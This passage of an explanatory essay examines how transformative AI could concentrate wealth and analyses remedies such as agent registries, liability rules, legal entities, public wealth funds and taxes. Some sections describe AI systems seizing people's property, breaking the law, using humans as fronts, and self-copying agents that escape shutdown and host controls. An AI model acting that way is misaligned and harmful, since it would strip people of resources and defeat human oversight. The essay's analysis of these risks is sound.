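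Patel pointed out to Trammell and Imas that some rich people already keep nearly all their wealth invested. Trammell thinks such people haven't taken over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Imas added that industrialists have usually wanted admiration as well as money, and so have built libraries. Much longer lives, or trusts that heirs can't break, would weaken these limits on how much wealth builds up.

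### Rich in robots, poor in land

Owners with a shrinking share could still have trouble buying anything whose supply can't grow. Trammell and Patel put the share of income that goes to natural resources at about 5%. If land's part of that 5% stays the same while the economy grows 10,000-fold, rents must also rise 10,000-fold, because the amount of land is fixed.

The person who saved half their income is 105 times richer. If the price of robots hasn't changed, they can buy 105 times as many, but they can rent only about 1% as much land. If they used to spend 1% of their income on the land that grew their food, that land would now take 95%. If they used to spend 2%, they could no longer afford it. The person who saved 95% of their income would need only 1.5% of it for land that used to take 1%.

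Better farming could reduce the land each person needs. Energy is less of a problem than land at first, because companies can build more solar farms until they run short of sites.

Owning some land would protect people better than owning only shares in robot makers, since the rent they receive would rise with the rent they pay. Trammell and Patel instead recommend that investors own capital that a shortage of natural resources won't soon limit. This makes sense for someone trying to keep up with the richest, but a person worried about affording food has more reason to own farmland.

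### The Malthusian race

The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until people can afford only the necessities. Korinek warns of a new Malthusian race between people and machines that reproduce.

Machines in such a race multiply as long as each one earns more than its upkeep. This hurts workers in two ways: competition from machines pushes pay down towards the cost of that upkeep, and machines use resources that people need. If a field earns its owner $1,000 a year from wheat and could earn $5,000 from solar panels that power machines, the owner will switch to solar panels unless wheat prices rise a lot. Workers would then earn less and pay more for bread, while the owner would earn five times as much from the field.

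Korinek finds that as machines become more productive, wages and the number of people fall towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- AI systems have no property rights, so people keep whatever machines earn beyond their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into the goods people need.
- Machines need something that only people can make.

Machines use land and energy, so the second condition is unlikely to hold. The third fails once production among machines is fully closed, leaving property rights as the remaining condition.

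Defenders of property rights for AI systems reply that trade would make people richer. They argue that new machines would make goods cheaper and pay rent to landowners, and that rising rents would discourage anyone from making too many machines.

The earlier example with fixed land shows when this works. Suppose output is the square root of the number of machines, multiplied by a productivity level that starts at 1, and each machine still needs 0.1 units of output for upkeep. If people own all the land and machines earn what they add to output, there are 25 machines and people receive 2.5 units in rent. Now suppose people sell nine-tenths of the land to the machines, spend the proceeds, and live on rent from the rest. The machines put everything they earn into upkeep and copies:

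| Productivity | Machines | Output | People's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Doubled | 361 | 38 | 1.9 |
| Quadrupled | 1,444 | 152 | 7.6 |

People lose four-fifths of their income at first. Once productivity has quadrupled, they receive three times their original income, although they would receive 40 units if they had kept all the land. In this example, their income falls towards zero only if they also sell or lose their last tenth of the land. Trade can therefore make landowners richer even in a crowded economy, but it does not help someone who has only their work to sell.

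### People and AI systems as separate owners

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, by the economist Jakub Growiec and two colleagues, describes a future dual economy in which AI systems build up capital alongside people and come to own nearly all of it. It makes no difference to people's incomes whether AI systems or foreigners own the capital that people don't. If foreigners owned 90% of a country's factories, its citizens would receive only a tenth of the profits, however fast output grew.

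Inequality among people might rise at first and then decline, because the human part of the economy would grow slowly while the AI part boomed. The decline would do little to protect people if both parts needed the same energy, land and minerals. Growiec and his colleagues think a conflict over these resources could lead capable AI systems to ignore people's property rights and take everything.

AI systems could come to control capital if managers hand over control to keep up with competitors, or if lawmakers grant AI systems legal personhood. AI systems could also use people as fronts or break the law.

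### Can an AI system own property?

An AI agent without legal personhood can't own what it earns. Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that old rules of property law could determine who owns those earnings. Under the rule of accession, the owner of a thing also owns what comes from it, so a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. An agent's copies and their earnings would therefore belong to the original's owner. Tyler Cowen has suggested instead that nobody owns copies that an agent makes without instructions.

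Sometimes nobody can trace an agent's owner, perhaps because the owner has hidden the connection to avoid tax. An ownerless tax-filing service that paid no tax itself could undercut competitors that pay tax. For such agents on rented cloud servers, Fagan favours the rule of first possession, which would give the agent to the first person to access its code and take control. If taking control cost more than the agent was worth, the government could offer a bounty. This is a proposal, so it is only weak evidence of what courts would decide.

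Companies and trusts could have a similar effect without any new rights for AI. In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern wrote about "independently wealthy software" and a company with no members. More conventionally, a rich person could leave money to a trust whose managers had to follow a program's advice and reinvest nearly all the profits. The trust would be the legal owner, but no living person could spend the money freely.

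US law requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets a year. A foundation that earned 30% and spent 5% would still grow by about 24% a year. Korinek sees large technology companies as an early version of the same thing, because they build up wealth while their shareholders have little control. So denying property rights to AI systems, Korinek's first condition, would not by itself keep capital in people's hands.

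### Would people's property stay theirs?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but doubts one of them, that people would still own the capital. If AI systems could own it too, he expects them to end up with all of it, because they would be the best investors. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares claiming property against a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

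History gives some support to this worry. Groups that were wealthy but had little other power have often lost their property. Shareholders who neither worked nor fought would also have little power beyond their wealth.

Trammell and Patel answer that people may keep some power even if production doesn't need them, because many of them could still do serious damage. A commenter on their essay replies that a weapon that kills people is little threat to a state that runs on machines, and that such a weapon gives the state a reason to want fewer people.

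According to the same comment, people could lose their capital without anyone breaking the law. Fast-changing technology creates new kinds of capital, and AI systems would identify the ones worth buying sooner than people would. An index fund, which holds small stakes in hundreds of companies, protects against this only if the new wealth appears in companies the fund can buy. Patel suspects that investing in the new wealth this way is getting harder as more of the gains go to private companies, while Trammell expects it to become easier again.

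These objections matter most if no government could restrain the AI systems. If courts still work, the larger problem is that so many people own almost nothing. thezvi wouldn't mind other people owning galaxies if he had plenty and could enjoy it in peace. But he points out that people with no capital and no wages would starve even if prices fell, unless somebody gave them money. He thinks a very small tax could support everyone in an economy that rich, as long as people still controlled the government that collected it.

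## Which remedies act on which part of the problem?

Registration and liability rules address the copying of agents. Rules about who owns and approves automated businesses address closed production, and public funds, cash payments and taxes address purchasing power. Few remedies help with more than one of these problems. Even if a government could trace every agent to its owner, millions of people might still have no income, and paying everyone a good dividend would not stop unregistered agents from multiplying.

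| Problem | Remedy | How it would work | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Registration | Links each agent and its copies to an owner | Agents can use services that don't ask for it |
| Copying | Liability | A named person or company pays for harm | The owner may vanish or have no money |
| Copying | Identity checks | Hosts and payment firms refuse unknown agents | Agents can pay in cryptocurrency |
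| Closed production | Human ownership or approval | People decide what companies are for | Approval becomes a formality |
| Closed production | Disclosure of trade | Shows how much output reaches people | Most trade between companies is harmless |
| Closed production | Competition law | Stops automated firms shutting others out | Competition speeds up automation |
| Closed production | Separate agent markets | Limits losses outside the market | Useful markets can't be sealed |
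| Purchasing power | Public wealth fund | Pays everyone a share of profits | Politicians can cut the dividend |
| Purchasing power | Cash transfers | Replace lost wages | Cost |
| Purchasing power | Tax on capital or computing | Moves income from owners to others | Owners move abroad or invest less |
| Purchasing power | Tax on land | Taxes something that can't move | Raises too little |

(The tax per automated task acts on layoffs, and circuit breakers act on crashes.)

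### Tracing agents to their owners

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an identity system that resembles car number plates. A registry gives each agent an identifier and links it to a responsible person or company. Someone who deals with the agent sees only the identifier, but the registry can reveal who is responsible if the agent does harm. A customer who wants a $5 translation could ignore the identifier, while a bank or a company that rents out AI chips could demand much more information. The registry would also need to record which agents each agent came from, because agents can copy themselves, split into versions or merge.

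Registration could be voluntary at first, so owners would need a reason to register their agents. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, suggests offering limited liability, which courts could withdraw from owners who abused it. US senator Mark Warner proposed a different incentive in July 2026. His AI AGENT Act would require large online platforms to admit registered agents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But the bill would register the companies that provide agents, which isn't enough to trace every copy.

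Qu and colleagues doubt that hosts or governments can prevent self-supporting agents altogether, because the agents can spread across countries and pay in cryptocurrency. They think controls would only make such agents rarer. That might be enough to stop a lineage from growing. In the earlier example, if hosts turned away half the attempts to set up a copy, each copy's daily chance of producing another would fall from 5% to 2.5%. That is below its 3% daily chance of shutting down, so the lineage would shrink.

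Qu and colleagues answer that even a few agents that are hard to shut down could do great damage, as early computer viruses did. That risk is a good reason to worry about fraud and hacking, but a group of copies that stays small won't push people out of the economy.

To keep agents away from unregulated money, Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI developers train models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person has told them to use it. This wouldn't stop someone who downloaded an open model and retrained it.

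### Who pays when an agent does harm?

Employers usually have to pay for harm that their employees do at work. The law firm Clifford Chance points out that this rule applies only when an employee did something wrong, and an autonomous agent isn't an employee. A California statute partly addresses this problem, since Baker McKenzie, another law firm, reads it as rejecting the idea that an AI system's autonomy breaks the chain of responsibility. Developers can also be liable for a faulty product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a case go ahead against the makers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide.

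Liability does little if nobody can find an agent's owner. Qu and colleagues suggest requiring agents to carry insurance or post a bond, and letting courts freeze their funds. A bond would also slow copying. If each copy in the earlier example needed a $100 bond, an agent would have to save for 35 days instead of ten to make one.

Legal personhood would give courts something to sue even without an owner. But it could also let machines build up wealth of their own, which Korinek warned against, so a remedy for untraceable agents might make the loss of purchasing power worse. Much depends on who owns the new legal person:

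- **The A-corp**, a proposal on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), would have AI managers but human owners, whose names would be on record. Courts could seize its assets.
- **Delaware's artificial intelligence company** would have one member, a person or an organisation, who must give it enough capital. A member who failed to do so would lose limited liability, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. These companies could operate only in a supervised trial. Spotlight Delaware (2026) expected lawmakers to introduce the bill in 2027.
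- **Argentina's non-human corporation**, which the government proposed in May 2026, could have no shareholders at all. Even so, the draft required a human representative for some acts and a human founder with unlimited liability for the company's first obligations, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that Argentina's plan for automated companies would leave nobody accountable. President Javier Milei replied that regulators could control a named legal entity more easily than software with no legal status. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that in August the government's leader in the Senate partly conceded, saying that a person or company would have to take responsibility for each automated company,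 though the wording was not yet settled.

A rule that allows either a person or a company to be responsible may be too weak. If the company can be automated, a chain of companies could satisfy the rule without reaching a person. A public register that had to name the people at the end of the chain would close this gap.

Four US states, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, have instead banned legal personhood for AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues that these bans change little for now, since AI systems already had no legal rights, but could rule out useful arrangements later. The bans also don't settle whether an AI system may run an ordinary corporation, which is one of the main ways a program could control wealth.

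### Keeping people in charge of production

Some laws already reserve decisions or jobs for people. In September 2026 California barred employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Employers there must also disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 24 of the Delaware Code* bars AI agents from holding nursing licences. These laws protect particular workers, but they wouldn't stop mines, factories and power companies from forming a closed loop.

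Requiring a person to approve every decision would slow companies down or become a formality. A manager with 1,000 decisions to approve in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. A narrower rule could require approval only for the few decisions that determine whom a company serves, especially the yearly decision about what to do with its profits. This rule would reduce output only slightly.

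Governments could also make automated companies disclose whom they trade with. Suppose a group of these companies sells $100 billion of goods, $97 billion of it to one another. Regulators could see this from the companies' invoices but not from their total revenue. The miller in the bread economy also sells nothing to households, so sales between companies aren't enough to show a problem. Regulators would have to trace goods to the final buyer and watch whether people's share was falling. Countries with value-added tax already require many of these invoices.

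Competition law could stop automated companies from fixing prices or refusing to deal with outsiders. But it could also make it harder for companies to compete less, as Critch wants them to. If rival mining companies agreed to keep their human managers, for example, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. A law requiring all of them to keep human managers would avoid this problem.

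Keeping agent markets apart from the human economy would limit the damage when those markets fail. If the law had limited loans against agents' tokens to a tenth of the tokens' value, the bank in the earlier example could have lost at most $10 million instead of $60 million. Agents could still book hotels and sell translations, so the market wouldn't have to be sealed to be safer. But the limit would have to cover every lender, or the risky loans would move to lenders it left out.

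Singapore's government has led a trial of AI agents, and authenticated agents have made live payments there. Tomar (2026), in *The Coming Era of Autonomous Economies*, says the trial found that identity, permissions and user control need work. The trial tested whether agents can act safely for their users, so it is weak evidence about whether a government could contain a large market of them.

### Comparing ways to share income

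*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares the main proposals for sharing income, in a theoretical model without numerical forecasts. In the long run, it finds these effects on inequality:

| Policy | Inequality in ownership | Inequality in income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or computing | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits for computing and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
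| Tax on land or energy | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI services | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Universal basic capital gives everyone company shares that they can't sell. In the other rows, the government pays the revenue out equally as a basic income.

The last row may be surprising. In the model, AI software can run on any suitable computer, so it becomes plentiful, while computers and robots stay scarce. The owners of computers and robots end up with nearly all the income, so a tax on AI services raises almost nothing. In the short run, the same tax could reduce inequality more than a tax on capital, because so few people own AI companies. It might also remain effective in the long run if a few companies could keep charging high prices for the best AI systems, which the model leaves open.

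Once machines do all the work, a 30% tax on capital income, paid out equally as a basic income, shrinks the gap between any two incomes by 30%. Suppose one person receives $10,000 from capital and another $110,000. The tax raises $36,000 and each gets $18,000 back, so they end up with $25,000 and $95,000. A public fund that owned 30% of all capital and paid out its profits equally would produce the same incomes. But owners can hide income from a tax or lobby to keep the basic income from rising, while payments from the fund grow automatically with profits.

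Growiec and his colleagues call a basic income neutral for inequality unless the way the government pays for it changes the result. But it does affect purchasing power. If one person has $10,000 and another has $100,000, giving each of them $10,000 leaves the gap at $90,000 but doubles what the poorer one can buy.

### A dividend from a tenth of American companies

The rise in US corporate profits in the second quarter of 2026, mentioned earlier, implies total profits of about $4.9 trillion a year. A fund that owned 10% of every company would be entitled to $490 billion before tax, or about $1,400 for each of roughly 340 million people.

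The dividend would grow if profits replaced wages. US GDP is about $32.5 trillion, judging by Citadel Securities' figure for AI investment. If about a sixth of that went to replacing worn-out buildings and equipment, and capital received all the rest, the fund could pay:

| Economy | Fund's income | Dividend per person |
|---|---|---|
| Profits as in mid-2026 | $490 billion | $1,400 |
| Capital receives all income | $2.7 trillion | $8,000 |
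| The same, with output ten times as large | $27 trillion | $80,000 |

These are upper limits, because the fund pays out everything and its companies reinvest nothing. At present, even a fund that owned every American company could pay people only about $14,000 each, so it couldn't replace most people's wages. It would work more like insurance, paying little while wages are good and much more if automation succeeds.

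The government would have to acquire the shares first. US households own $40 trillion of shares, so buying a tenth of them would cost $4 trillion. The government could instead require large companies to hand over new shares worth 0.5% of the total each year, and its stake would reach 10% in about 20 years. Either way, the fund would need to exist before most people lost their wages.

Alaska already has a small version. Its Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, most recently $1,000 in 2025. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and politicians have since set the amount each year instead of following the old formula. So a public fund can last a long time, but people can't count on its payments unless the law makes them hard to cut.

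Cash transfers could start sooner, because the government doesn't need to buy anything first. Paying everyone $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion, an eighth of US GDP, though many people would pay part of it back in taxes. Growiec and his colleagues report that trials of basic income have generally done little to discourage work and have improved well-being. Trials can't show how an economy would respond to a permanent payment to everyone, and no country has introduced one.

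### Taxes that are hard to escape

Capital can move abroad more easily than workers, so a country that taxes it heavily may lose investment to one that doesn't. Governments could agree on a minimum rate, but each would gain by undercutting the others. They could also tax companies on their sales in the country, wherever their factories are. This works only while companies need that country's customers, so it would be weakest against companies that had stopped selling to people.

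High taxes can also slow growth. In the earlier growth formula, an economy that saves 30% of its income grows by 8% a year. Suppose the government takes 30% of that income and gives it to people who spend it all, while owners still save 30% of what remains. Total saving falls to 21% of income and growth to 3.5%, so the economy doubles every 20 years instead of every nine. This is a large loss, but someone with no capital and no wages would have gained nothing from the faster growth.

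A tax on consumption discourages saving less than a tax on all output does, and Growiec and his colleagues cite work that favours it while wages are still falling. But it raises too little if machines use most of the output. In the bread economy, when output consists of bread worth 5 and ovens worth 95, a 20% tax on bread raises 1, while a 20% tax on all output raises 20.

A land tax is hard to avoid because land can't be moved abroad, and factories and data centres need it. But natural resources account for less than 5% of income. In the United States, 5% of GDP is about $1.6 trillion, so even a tax that took all of it would raise less than $4,800 per person a year. The tax would raise more if machines and people came to compete for land, which is also when people would most need the money. An energy tax has similar advantages and is easy to collect, since meters already record how much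 electricity a data centre uses.

Permits would act on both production and purchasing power. In a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, countries would agree to cap how many robots and how much computing companies could build, sell the permits to the highest bidders, and pay the revenue to citizens. The cap would limit how fast machines could multiply. Because companies would have to pay before building, the charge would be harder to avoid than a tax on later profits. However, a country outside the agreement could build as many robots as it liked.
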